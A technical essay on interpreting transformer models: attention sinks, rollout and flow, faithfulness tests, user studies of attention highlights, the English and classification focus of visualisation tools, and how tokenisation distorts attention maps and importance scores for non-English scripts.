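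The survey calls a token a sink if the total attention it receives from all tokens is more than τ times the average. The attention each token gives sums to 1, so the average received is also 1, and a sink is a token that receives more than τ. Su and colleagues mention 1,000 as a possible value for τ, which a token can exceed only in a text of more than 1,000 tokens. Finding sinks in single sentences requires a much lower threshold.

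On the cause, the evidence now strongly supports the no-op idea. If softmax creates sinks by forcing the weights to sum to 1, then loosening this rule should remove them. One variant adds 1 to the denominator:

weight of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

If a query matches none of three tokens and all its scaled products are −3, ordinary softmax still gives each token a weight of 0.33. The variant gives each 0.04, so the head can contribute very little to the output. In the experiments that Su and colleagues describe, the variant cut the share of attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

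Another remedy is a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. Gating lowered the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 include such gates, so their attention maps may look quite different from an older model's for the same sentence.

The function of sinks is less clear. One proposal is that they act as a constant, adding nearly the same small vector to every token whatever the text. Another is that they stop tokens from mixing so much that their hidden states become alike. A third is that the sink is a fixed reference point for the other hidden states, but Su and colleagues note that most of the evidence for this is correlational. Researchers also don't yet know how sinks develop during training or what makes their value vectors shrink.

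Sinks may also matter to the model's output, however. In one Qwen model, removing 3 of 6,144 specialised subnetworks made the sinks collapse, and the model then produced repetitive, uninformative text. The removal may have broken other things too, so it doesn't prove that losing the sinks caused the damage. Still, hiding [SEP] in exBERT only makes the other tokens easier to see, and doesn't show how the model would behave without [SEP].

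### Following attention through the layers

The length correction deals with one layer at a time, but by the upper layers each position holds a mixture of many input tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace this mixture back to the input.

They first average the attention weights over all heads in a layer, which gives a table W. Each layer also adds its input to the result of the attention step, so part of every vector passes straight through. Rollout assumes that this part is half:

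A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

I is a table in which each token gives all its attention to itself. Multiplying the tables of all layers then gives the share that each input token has in each final vector:

rollout = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A₁

For example, a model might have two layers and two tokens, [CLS] and "dull". In layer 1, [CLS] gives 0.4 of its attention to "dull", and "dull" gives 0.8 of its attention to [CLS]. In layer 2, [CLS] gives 0.8 to "dull". The shares after adjusting for the part that passes through are as follows.

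| Row of the adjusted table | Share from [CLS] | Share from "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The word "dull" makes up 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the final [CLS] vector. The last layer's attention map shows 0.8, more than twice as much. The map's figure is too high because it leaves out the part of [CLS] that passes through the layer unchanged, and because the vector at "dull" already contains some of [CLS].

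Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the output. They estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

They tested both on a small six-layer transformer that had to predict whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared these changes with the attention scores for [CLS].

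| Rank correlation with the effect of blanking out a token | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

This is direct evidence about a transformer, which the 2019 experiments did not provide, and it is consistent with their results. Raw attention in the upper layers is a poor guide to which words matter. Rollout and flow are much better guides in this small model.

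The improvement nearly disappeared in a more realistic test. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The test used only 100 sentences, and gradients are an imperfect standard, but these low correlations give little reason to trust a rollout visualisation of a BERT classifier.

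Several simplifications in rollout may cause this. Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it assumes that exactly half of each vector passes through unchanged. In models that read from left to right, it also gives too much weight to the first tokens, which all later tokens can attend to, unless the user corrects for this. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses the method on regression models, states that rollout describes movement through attention rather than the hidden states.

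Rollout does not target a class either, so it produces the same picture for "favourable" as for "unfavourable". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines attention with gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation to produce a separate picture for each class. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) lists further methods that combine attention, gradients and hidden states, but argues that even these do not filter out features irrelevant to the chosen class.

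### Testing whether scores are faithful

The correlations above compare one set of scores with another, and neither may be right. A more direct test removes the tokens that a method ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. The reverse test keeps only those tokens and checks whether the output stays the same. Researchers usually call the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

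comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top tokens)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top tokens alone)

Here f is the target value, often the probability of the predicted class. A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency that is close to zero or negative.

For example, the invented classifier gave the review "Superb, brilliant acting, but a dull plot" a score of 2.0, and −1.4 without "Superb" and "brilliant". Shapley values rank these two words highest, so removing them gives a comprehensiveness of 2.0 − (−1.4) = 3.4. Occlusion ranks "acting" and "brilliant" highest. If the review scores 1.5 without those words, the comprehensiveness is only 0.5, so Shapley values do better on this test. If "Superb, brilliant" alone scores 3.2, its sufficiency is −1.2. The two words are more than enough for a favourable label, partly because "dull" has been removed.

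The result depends on how many tokens count as "top", so it is sensible to repeat the test with several numbers. Removing any five words from a sentence may lower the score, so a method passes only if removing its top five lowers the score more than removing five random ones.

As with occlusion, the main objection is that removing words creates unnatural text, and the output may change for that reason alone. The problem is worse here because the test can remove half the words of a review at once. Putting a [MASK] token in each gap doesn't solve this for a fine-tuned classifier, which may never have seen [MASK] during fine-tuning.

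The test may also favour occlusion, LIME and Shapley values, because they all work by removing words, as the test does. A method that ranks words by how much the odd gaps they leave disrupt the model could score very well. Replacing a word with a natural alternative, as PAIR did when it changed "actress" to "actor", avoids much of the problem, but someone has to find an alternative for each word.

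### How the methods compare

In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) built attention into the Shapley value, an established way of scoring tokens. They compared the result with removal-based scores, gradient-based scores and attention weights alone. They concluded that attention can usefully contribute to an explanation, even though the weights do not directly determine the output.

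Their method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of class k's score with respect to that weight, and averages the results over all L layers and H heads:

M_k = (1 / LH) · Σ (attention weights × positive gradients for class k)

This ties attention to a particular class. The simplest of the method's three versions treats the tokens as players in a game, where a group's value is the sum of its members' entries in the [CLS] row of M_k. Each token's Shapley value is therefore its own entry in that row, so there is no need to run the model on thousands of shortened texts. However, the scores match the model's behaviour only as far as this simplified game does, and setting negative gradients to zero hides the words that count against the class.

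*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) set out to compare integrated gradients, attention rollout and Kernel SHAP on a sentiment classifier. Kernel SHAP was awkward to apply to a text transformer, and the study used it mainly for qualitative analysis.

Importance scores are already designed to show which words mattered, so it is fair to ask why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention, a question *Order in the Court* (2021) credits to Bastings and Filippova. Someone who only wants to know which words led to a label has little reason to start with attention. But importance scores don't show which head connected a pronoun to a name, and an attention map is still the natural place to start for that question.

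### Do the pictures help people?

Even a faithful visualisation is of little use if it doesn't help the person looking at it. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested attention highlights with five medical experts. Each expert sorted 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. XLNet, a transformer, suggested a type for each article and was usually right (average F1 score 0.97).

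The experts saw the article's abstract in one of four forms: plain, with darker backgrounds behind words that received more attention, with those words in darker text, or with a bar under each word. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability had been.

Participants rated the highlights poorly. Carvallo and colleagues report average ratings from 1.57, for bars on broad syntheses (overviews that draw on several reviews), to 2.58, for background shading on systematic reviews. Participants rated the probability above 4 for every type of article. Bars received the lowest average even though people can compare lengths more precisely than shades.

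| Display | Mental demand | Frustration | Experts' rating of their own performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 46.1 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background shading | 37.2 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker text | 49.1 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

Shading made the work feel less demanding, but the experts were least frustrated and most satisfied with their own performance without highlights. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this may be because the experts already knew the plain version of the site.

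With five participants, the differences between displays are uncertain. The ratings also measure how helpful the highlights seemed, not whether the experts sorted articles more accurately with them. The highlights showed raw attention from the last layer, averaged over all heads, which was a poor guide to the important words in Abnar and Zuidema's small model. The experts may have disliked these highlights for marking the wrong words. If so, a more faithful method could do better with the same shading.

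## Were these tools built for English and for classification?

People who study visualisation tools for transformers often claim that developers designed most of them for English and for classification, but the better evidence supports a narrower claim. Younes, whose thesis compares models that find names in Arabic and English, makes the broader claim several times and twice attributes it to a 2020 survey by Braşoveanu and Andonie, but the survey contains no such statement.

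### What the survey reports

Braşoveanu and Andonie examined about 50 papers with transformer visualisations. They dropped any that used only ordinary bar and line charts or did not deal with language, and sorted most of the rest into two groups.

The first group has 12 papers, each on one topic, such as whether attention explains a model's output. One is about what makes a model multilingual, and another is about testing models on languages with few resources. In their survey, Braşoveanu and Andonie also mention BERT Lang Street, a dashboard that tracks how well BERT models do in various languages and tasks, but they left it out of both groups because it mostly shows tables.

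The second group has six tools and studies, including BertViz, exBERT, VisBERT and AttViz, that try to show a whole model. The survey compares them on ten features, such as whether they show attention maps, individual layers or errors. Language and task are not among the ten, so the comparison can't show how many tools are limited to English or to classification.

Braşoveanu and Andonie criticise the tools for other reasons. Only exBERT and AttViz address the text corpus, although a bad corpus can cause many of a model's errors. Only one of the six, Clark and colleagues' study of BERT's attention, discusses errors seriously. Braşoveanu and Andonie also see a lot of room for improvement in how tools show inputs and outputs.

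The survey offers a counterexample on tasks in AllenNLP Interpret, which handles coreference resolution (finding all the expressions that refer to the same thing) and named entity recognition. For many general explanation libraries, Braşoveanu and Andonie found hardly any use on text at all.

In a passage on T3-Vis, LIT and InterpreT, Younes repeats the claim without citing the survey. He describes most such tools as designed for "English-only classification or generation tasks", which is more accurate because it includes generation. But InterpreT was first demonstrated on a labelling task, finding aspect terms in reviews.

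### How much of the research is only in English?

*Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022) provides the best counts. It classifies all 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, a major conference on language technology. The table shows the share of these papers that tested their methods only on English, for all talks and for some subject areas.

| Area | Papers | English only |
|---|---|---|
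| All talks | 461 | 69.4% |
| Interpretability and analysis | 18 | 88.9% |
| Dialogue systems | 42 | 90.5% |
| Information extraction | 36 | 80.6% |
| Machine learning methods | 42 | 66.7% |
| Translation and multilinguality | 58 | 0% |

In the interpretability area, 16 of the 18 papers used only English. That is well above the average for all talks, but the translation and multilinguality papers lower that average. Without them, about 79% of talks used only English, which would be about 14 of 18 papers. Interpretability research was therefore only slightly more focused on English than the rest of the field.

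The 18 papers are also a small part of the interpretability work at the conference. About 54 talks contributed to interpretability. Only 12 of those were in the interpretability area, and four were in translation and multilinguality.

Papers that advanced both multilinguality and interpretability were very rare. Ruder and colleagues looked for papers that contributed to at least two of four goals: multilinguality, fairness, efficiency and interpretability. They found 26, of which 22 involved efficiency. The other four, under 1% of all the papers they examined, combined two or more of the remaining goals.

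They also checked ten papers from BlackboxNLP 2021, a workshop on interpretability. Nine dealt with interpretability alone and only in English. The tenth compared how models represent the sound of words across languages. Younes cites this as evidence that most BlackboxNLP papers focus on English, which may be true, but ten papers from one year are a small sample.

Researchers' training often starts with English data and classification tasks. Ruder and colleagues asked teachers about the first experiment in their introductory courses and received 71 responses. More than three quarters of the teachers used English data, although in about two thirds of the classes most students shared a first language other than English. Sentiment analysis was the most common first task, at 31.9%, and another 10.1% of teachers began with topic classification.

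Keeping a familiar set-up is useful because it lets researchers change one thing at a time, but Ruder and colleagues object that this works badly when the factors affect each other. A method might explain an English model well and a Czech one poorly, and tests on English alone would not reveal the difference.

Younes knew of only one earlier interpretability study of transformers for Arabic. It examined which layers and neurons hold information about word structure and dialect, and found word structure mostly in the lower layers and dialect in the higher ones.

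All these counts are several years old, and there is now a body of research on multilingual interpretability. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) has a section on how such models handle several languages, transfer abilities between them and come to favour some over others. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applies three methods, including the logit lens, to four models in English, French, German, Dutch and Chinese. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compares multilingual interpretability methods.

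These papers don't show whether the share of English-only work has fallen. None of the five languages in the 2025 study uses a right-to-left script, such as Arabic or Hebrew, and four of the five use the Latin alphabet.

### How much of it is about classification?

There is less evidence on whether the tools were built for classification. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that existing methods are mainly designed for text classification, and ask how to extend them to tasks such as named entity recognition, text generation and summarisation. They review many methods but don't count how many are limited to classification.

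Sun and colleagues expect attention-based methods to carry over to other tasks to some extent. They are less hopeful about importance scores, because "it is hard to connect a specific token with the entire text sequence". That is a fair worry for summarisation, where the output is a whole text, but it doesn't apply to named entity recognition, where each label belongs to one word.

Younes also cites this review for both parts of the claim. The review supports the part about classification, but its list of open problems doesn't include other languages.

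*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies that used explanations to let people correct a model. In one, crowdworkers looked at LIME scores for ten predictions by a classifier of newsgroup posts and picked out words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier performed better on new texts after every round.

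All 15 studies used only English data, and 13 of them included text classification. One of the other two had a model decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is also a kind of classification. The last had a model answer questions about tables. None of the 15 involved sequence labelling.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni relay one possible reason, that people without special training can easily judge which words should matter for a topic. Tasks such as parsing require some knowledge of linguistics, so experiments on them cost more. This can't be the whole explanation, since most people can recognise the name of a person or a city without knowing linguistics. On language, they point out that it is hard to analyse explanations in a language one doesn't speak well, and to recruit participants who do.

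This evidence is only loosely related to transformer visualisations because just two of the 15 studies used BERT or a similar model. Many of the others used much simpler classifiers that count words.

### What individual tools cover

The table compares eight tools. A question mark means that the answer is uncertain, not that the tool lacks the feature.

| Tool | Original demonstration | Later documentation | Joins subwords into words? | Right-to-left text? |
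|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz | English; text generation and sentence pairs | Most Hugging Face text models; English–German example | No option described | Younes uses it for Arabic; token order ? |
| exBERT | English; predicting hidden or next words | Corpus search in English only | No, but each piece gets its word's grammatical label | ? |
| VisBERT | English; question answering | ? | ? | ? |
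| InterpreT | English; marking aspect terms, resolving pronouns | ? | ? | ? |
| AttViz | English; news topics | ? | ? | ? |
| LIT | English; classification and generation | Scores for classification, regression and generation | Yes, in the Sequence Salience view | ? |
| AllenNLP Interpret | Sentiment analysis, among others; language ? | Classification, reading comprehension, entity recognition and coreference (from the 2020 survey) | ? | ? |
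| Inseq | ? | Text generation and translation; English–Italian example | ? | ? |

Most of the demonstrations were in English, but they were not mainly of classification. AttViz is the only tool in the table whose original demonstration is known to have used only text classification. Outside the table, T3-Vis was demonstrated on classifying questions by topic, and the tool by Escolano and colleagues on translation between English, Spanish and French.

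The biggest unknown is how well these tools display right-to-left text. Younes built BertViz into a dashboard for Arabic and English, so BertViz can display attention between Arabic tokens. But that doesn't show that the tokens appear in an order an Arabic reader would find natural.

### Two different biases

The claim treats English and classification as a single limitation, but they affect different tools in different ways.

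Attention tools have little to do with classification, because attention weights and hidden states don't require a class label. Vig presented BertViz as a tool for "language representation models", and neither his examples nor exBERT's main ones involved a classifier.

Visualising attention doesn't depend on English either. Users can load a multilingual model into BertViz without changing the calculation. Yeh and colleagues also applied AttentionViz to ViT, a transformer that processes images. Braşoveanu and Andonie mention that researchers later reused one of Vig's designs, a heat map of averaged attention, to analyse proteins.

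exBERT relies on English more heavily because of the labelled reference text behind its corpus search. An Arabic version would need a labelled Arabic text, but the search method itself would not have to change.

Tools that compute importance scores are the most biased towards classification, because a classifier usually has one obvious output to explain, while a model that labels each token has many. LIT, for instance, does not compute importance scores for token labels.

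The limitation is in the software, not the mathematics, since a gradient can start from any output value, including the score for B-LOC at "Brooklyn". Ruder and colleagues write that attribution methods cannot directly provide rationales (the words that justify a decision) for models that label sequences. This is true in that someone must first choose a label to explain, but the methods can still be used.

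English also dominates the data for checking explanations. One common check compares a tool's importance scores with the words that people have marked as the reasons for a label. In 2022, Ruder and colleagues knew of no such data in languages other than English. Without such data in Arabic, researchers can't check whether a heat map for an Arabic text agrees with an Arabic reader's judgement.

That kind of agreement only tests plausibility, though. Faithfulness tests that remove the top-scoring words don't need anyone to mark the important words first, so a lack of annotated data is no reason to run them only in English.

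## What goes wrong on screen when the text is not English?

Most display problems start with the tokeniser. A tokeniser built mostly from English text splits ordinary Greek or Hindi words into pieces, sometimes single letters, and many tools then draw each piece as if it were a word.

### How many tokens a word becomes

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokeniser produces per word. A fertility of 1 means every word in the text is in the tokeniser's vocabulary. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) compared multilingual BERT (mBERT), which covers 104 languages, with nine single-language models. mBERT split English, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese words into about as many pieces as the dedicated tokenisers did, but it split Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish words into many more. Only 5.6% of the vocabulary of AraBERT, an Arabic model, also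 appears in mBERT's, so mBERT builds many Arabic words from smaller pieces.

Current models still split words into more tokens in some European languages than in others. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) measured tokens per word, known as fertility, for nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, Dutch and German typically needed 1.4 to 1.9 tokens per word, while Finnish, Maltese, Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian, Hungarian and Greek needed 2.6 to 3.1.

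Older models can split words into many more tokens. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found that GPT-2 needs an average of 7.5 tokens per Hindi word. GPT-2 is one of the three models that BertViz's neuron view supports, so a ten-word Hindi sentence would fill about 75 rows there.

Another way to compare languages is to count the tokens each one needs for the same content. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, did this with 2,000 sentences professionally translated into 200 languages. The table shows each language's token count as a multiple of the English count. XLM-R is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa.

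| Language | RoBERTa and GPT-2 | GPT-4 | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.01 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| Simplified Chinese | 3.21 | 1.91 | 0.97 |
| Standard Arabic | 4.40 | 3.04 | 1.18 |
| Bulgarian | 5.51 | 2.64 | 1.16 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 18.76 | 15.05 | 4.43 |

Heavy splitting of Arabic text comes from the match between tokeniser and language, not from Arabic itself. XLM-R uses nearly as few tokens for Arabic as for English, while RoBERTa uses more than four times as many for Arabic. The tokeniser of an Arabic BERT model needed about 1.8 times as many tokens for English as for Arabic.

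Newer tokenisers have helped some languages far more than others. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokeniser and 1.57 times as many with the one that GPT-4o and GPT-5 use. With the newer tokeniser, Odia still needs 5 times as many tokens as English, and Santali nearly 14 times as many.

Comparing languages by fertility (tokens per word) can overstate how many more tokens one needs than another. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides each language's fertility by that of English and treats the result as how many times more tokens the same meaning takes, which gives 7.4 for Amharic with GPT-5's tokeniser. But languages with long words need fewer words to express the same meaning. If an English sentence has 20 words at 1.2 tokens each and its Finnish translation has 14 words at 3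 tokens each, the fertility ratio is 2.5, but the token counts are 24 and 42, a ratio of 1.75. Somide acknowledges that counting words works badly for languages such as Kinyarwanda, and therefore also reports characters and bytes per token.

### What splitting does to an attention map

Somide cites figures of about 1.2 tokens per word for English and 3.1 for Greek and Maltese from *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026). The figures below are for a 20-word sentence in BERT-base, which has 144 heads, at 1.2 and 3 tokens per word.

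| | 1.2 tokens per word | 3 tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP] | 26 | 62 |
| Attention weights in one head | 676 | 3,844 |
| Attention weights in all 144 heads | 97,344 | 553,536 |
| Average weight | 0.038 | 0.016 |

The second sentence has 2.5 times the fertility but 5.7 times as many weights, because the table grows with the square of the number of tokens. Its lines are also fainter on average, since each token's attention adds up to the same total but is divided among more tokens. A reader comparing the two pictures may conclude that the model's attention is less focused in Greek than in English, but the tokeniser alone could produce that difference.

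Long texts may not fit. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, enough for about 425 words at a fertility of 1.2 tokens per word but only 170 at a fertility of 3. If the software cuts off the rest, the visualisation shows only the beginning of the text.

This is easy to check before drawing anything. Petrov and colleagues have a web page that compares the lengths of the same sentences across languages and tokenisers. One sample of ordinary text is probably enough to choose between tokenisers, because *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* found the same ranking of six models on Ukrainian news and on encyclopaedia articles.

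Users who can choose their model can pick one made for the language. On Turkish text, the multilingual model mmBERT produces 41% more tokens per word than the Turkish tokeniser in *TabiBERT* (2025), even though mmBERT's vocabulary has 256,000 entries. But a finished model needs some retraining before it can use a new tokeniser. Rust and colleagues had to retrain mBERT's input vectors to give it dedicated tokenisers, which improved its results in 20 of 24 combinations of language and task. Visualising the new model also doesn't explain the old one's errors. When the model can't be changed, the practical remedy is to merge the tokens after it has run.

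### Merging tokens into words

Clark and colleagues used a simple rule in their study of BERT's attention. They summed the attention that the pieces of a word receive and averaged the attention that the pieces give:

weight from word A to word B = (1 / number of tokens in A) · Σ αᵢⱼ

The sum covers every token i in A and every token j in B.

For example, suppose a tokeniser splits the first word of the Turkish sentence "evlerden geldik" ("we came from the houses") into "evl" and "##erden" and keeps the second whole. The weights are invented and leave out the special tokens.

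| From ↓ to → | evl | ##erden | geldik |
|---|---|---|---|
| evl | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ##erden | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| geldik | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Adding the first two columns gives the attention weight from each piece to the whole word "evlerden", which is 0.6 for "evl" and 0.8 for "##erden". Averaging those two rows gives the word's attention weight to itself, 0.7.

| From ↓ to → | evlerden | geldik |
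|---|---|---|
| evlerden | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| geldik | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each row still sums to 1. If the rule also summed the rows, the first row would total 2, and "evlerden" would seem to give twice as much attention as "geldik".

Merging the pieces of a word hides which piece received the most attention. Of the 0.6 attention weight from "geldik" to "evlerden", 0.5 goes to the second piece of "evlerden". Merging also turns attention between pieces of the same word into attention from the word to itself, so a head that links each piece to the one before it may appear to link most words to themselves.

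Summing attention over a word's tokens also gives higher scores to words with more tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a six-token word receives six times as much as a one-token word, which could be mistaken for a preference for rare words or foreign names. Comparing each word's share of attention with its share of the tokens reveals this effect. If attention is spread evenly, a word that makes up 6 of 30 tokens should receive about 0.2 of it.

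Methods that combine layers should merge word pieces into words only after combining the layers. If two layers both have the token table above, multiplying the token tables and then merging gives a weight of 0.70 from "geldik" to "evlerden". Merging first gives 0.66, because the merged tables no longer show which piece passed information on. Both figures leave out rollout's adjustment for residual connections.

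BertViz leaves the merging to its users. Hugging Face's fast tokenisers make this easier because they record which word each token came from.

### Merging importance scores

Importance scores have no single correct merging rule. Suppose that the two pieces of "evlerden" score 0.4 and 0.2 and that "geldik" scores 0.5.

| Word | Token scores | Sum | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evlerden | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
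| geldik | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding up the token scores in each word makes "evlerden" the most important word, while averaging them or taking the largest makes it "geldik". The choice of method seldom matters in English, where most words are a single token, but it can change much of the ranking at three tokens per word.

For methods with completeness, such as integrated gradients, summing the scores of a word's pieces is better than averaging them because the word scores still add up to the change in the target, which they don't after averaging. However, if two pieces score 0.6 and −0.5, their sum is only 0.1, so the word looks unimportant although both pieces had a strong effect.

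Unsigned scores, such as the length of a gradient, are harder to merge into word scores. Summing them inflates the scores of words with many pieces, and averaging them understates words in which only one piece scores high. If the two methods give different top words, it is best to show both rankings.

Occlusion and Shapley values can avoid the problem by removing whole words. Removing one piece of a word at a time tends to give scores that are too low, because the model may still recognise the word from the remaining pieces. It can also leave a fragment that means something else.

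### Unreadable symbols

Computers store text as bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic or Cyrillic letter two, and a Chinese character usually three. GPT-2 and many later models use byte-level tokenisers, which build their vocabulary from bytes instead of characters and so can handle any script.

Many bytes have no printable form, so GPT-2's tokeniser gives each byte a visible stand-in. English letters stand for themselves, but the Arabic article "al-", which is two letters and four bytes, becomes `Ø§ÙĦ`. If a tool prints the vocabulary entries as they are, every Arabic label looks like this. The model receives the correct text, and only the labels are wrong. The tool can fix them by having the tokeniser decode each token back into text before printing it.

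Decoding fails when a token holds only part of a character. GPT-2 splits 言, the Japanese character for "say", into three tokens, represented by the stand-ins `è`, `¨` and `Ģ`. Decoding these tokens one at a time produces three question-mark symbols.

Such fragments are common in some scripts. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokeniser needs three tokens for more than 65% of the Chinese characters used in Japanese. The tokeniser also splits a Shan word for "you", which consists of a consonant and three marks, into nine tokens. A plot of attention between these nine tokens shows how the model handles the encoding of one short word, and should not be read as showing grammar. The tokens need to be merged at least into whole characters, by the same rules as for words.

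Tokenisers that aren't byte-level can lose text, because they replace characters missing from their vocabulary with a special token for unknown text, usually [UNK]. Rust and colleagues found very few unknown tokens in their nine languages. Petrov and colleagues tested Google's Flan-T5 on 200 languages and found that more than 10% of the text became unknown in over 40% of them. Two different words that both turn into [UNK] have the same label on screen and the same token vector, so no attention map can show how the model told their meanings apart. The only remedy is a model that covers the script.

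### Right-to-left text

Computers store Arabic and Hebrew in reading order, so the first token is the first word of the sentence, even though it appears on the right. Transformers need no special treatment for this, and even a "left-to-right" model processes an Arabic sentence from its first word to its last. Problems arise only when a tool draws the result.

A browser normally lays out Arabic words from right to left. But if a tool puts each token in its own box, as some heat maps do, the browser arranges the boxes in the direction of the page, so on an English page the words of an Arabic sentence appear in reverse order. BertViz and exBERT are less prone to this problem because they list tokens from top to bottom.

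Even in a vertical list, subwords can be hard to read. Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so a piece cut from the middle of a word may look different on its own. The hash marks that show a piece continues a word can also mislead. On an English page they appear to the left of an Arabic piece, where the piece ends, so they seem to mean that the word continues after the piece when they actually mean that it began before it.

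In a square attention map, reversing the order of the columns mirrors the patterns. With the first token on the left, a head that attends to the previous token produces a line close to the diagonal from top left to bottom right. If the columns start on the right, as an Arabic reader might expect, the same weights produce a line from top right to bottom left. Either layout is fine, but maps being compared should use the same one.

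Web-based tools can correct the token order by setting the whole sentence's text direction to right-to-left (`dir="rtl"` in HTML). Printing each token's position number beside it also lets readers check the order, even if they don't know the language. Testing a tool on a short sentence whose order is known takes a minute and is safer than relying on an English-only demonstration.

### Text without spaces

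Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese don't separate words with spaces, so tokens per word has no fixed meaning for them. For this reason, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses tokens per character for all its languages. Hakimov and colleagues also count Chinese by character, and warn that the result isn't comparable with their other figures.

Chinese can look heavily split or hardly split at all, depending on the unit:

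- *BLOOM* (2022) reports 1.50 tokens per Chinese word for a dedicated tokeniser, against 1.15 for English, on texts in which annotators had marked the words.
- In *Beyond Fertility* (2025), Chinese has the highest fertility of all the languages tested, which the paper puts down to its script and lack of word boundaries.
- Gubler counts characters and gets 0.67 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose tokens often cover several characters.

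Merging tokens is also harder. BERT's tokenisers treat every Chinese character as a separate word and add no hash marks. "Brooklyn" in Chinese is 布鲁克林, four characters chosen for their sound, and the last one means "forest" by itself. A program that merges tokens by looking for hash marks would leave all four separate, and a heat map might highlight "forest" in a sentence about New York. LIT's version of LIME, by contrast, splits text at spaces and punctuation, so a whole Chinese clause could receive a single score.

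The remedy for both is to run a word segmenter, a program that finds likely word boundaries, and use its output as the units. Segmenters can place these boundaries differently, so a caption should name the one used.

Some tokens are longer than a word. With Gemma 3, Gubler found 0.37 tokens per Thai character, or nearly three characters per token, and such a token can contain the end of one word and the start of the next. Rules that merge token scores into word scores cannot divide that token's score between the two words. Removing a word and retokenising the text still works, although the neighbouring tokens may change too.

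### Pieces that mean nothing

Subwords don't always match the meaningful parts of a word, called morphemes. The Turkish word "evlerden" has three morphemes: "ev" (house), "ler" (plural) and "den" (from). But the tokenizer in the example above split it into "evl" and "##erden", and neither piece is a morpheme or a sequence of whole morphemes. A high score for "evl" therefore doesn't show that the model relied on "house".

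Arimbur and colleagues measured how often a tokeniser's cuts inside words fall on boundaries between morphemes, using about 60,000 Hindi and 42,000 Marathi words. The first row gives the result of cutting after every character.

| Tokeniser | Correct cuts, Hindi | Correct cuts, Marathi | Tokens per Hindi word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut after every character | 14% | 15% | 6.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 20% | 4.99 |
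| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 20% | 28% | 3.37 |
| Sarvam-30B | 34% | 34% | 2.78 |

Even the tokeniser of Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, puts about two thirds of its splits in the wrong place. DeepSeek-V3's tokeniser does no better on Hindi than splitting the text at every possible point. GPT-4's older tokeniser finds 98% of the Marathi boundaries, but only because it splits the text almost everywhere.

The reference data has weaknesses. Its makers generated some of it from lists of stems and endings, and Arimbur and colleagues left out words whose spelling changes where two morphemes meet. Still, the gap is too wide to treat subwords as units of meaning in these languages. Younes cites earlier studies that found a similar mismatch in Arabic.

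Merging the pieces into words removes the false detail but can leave too little detail. In Arabic, "wa-sa-yaktubuna-ha" ("and they will write it") is written as one word, so a heat map would show a single score for it, compared with five for the English. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) makes the same point about Malayalam, in which one word can carry several morphemes, such as those for tense and person.

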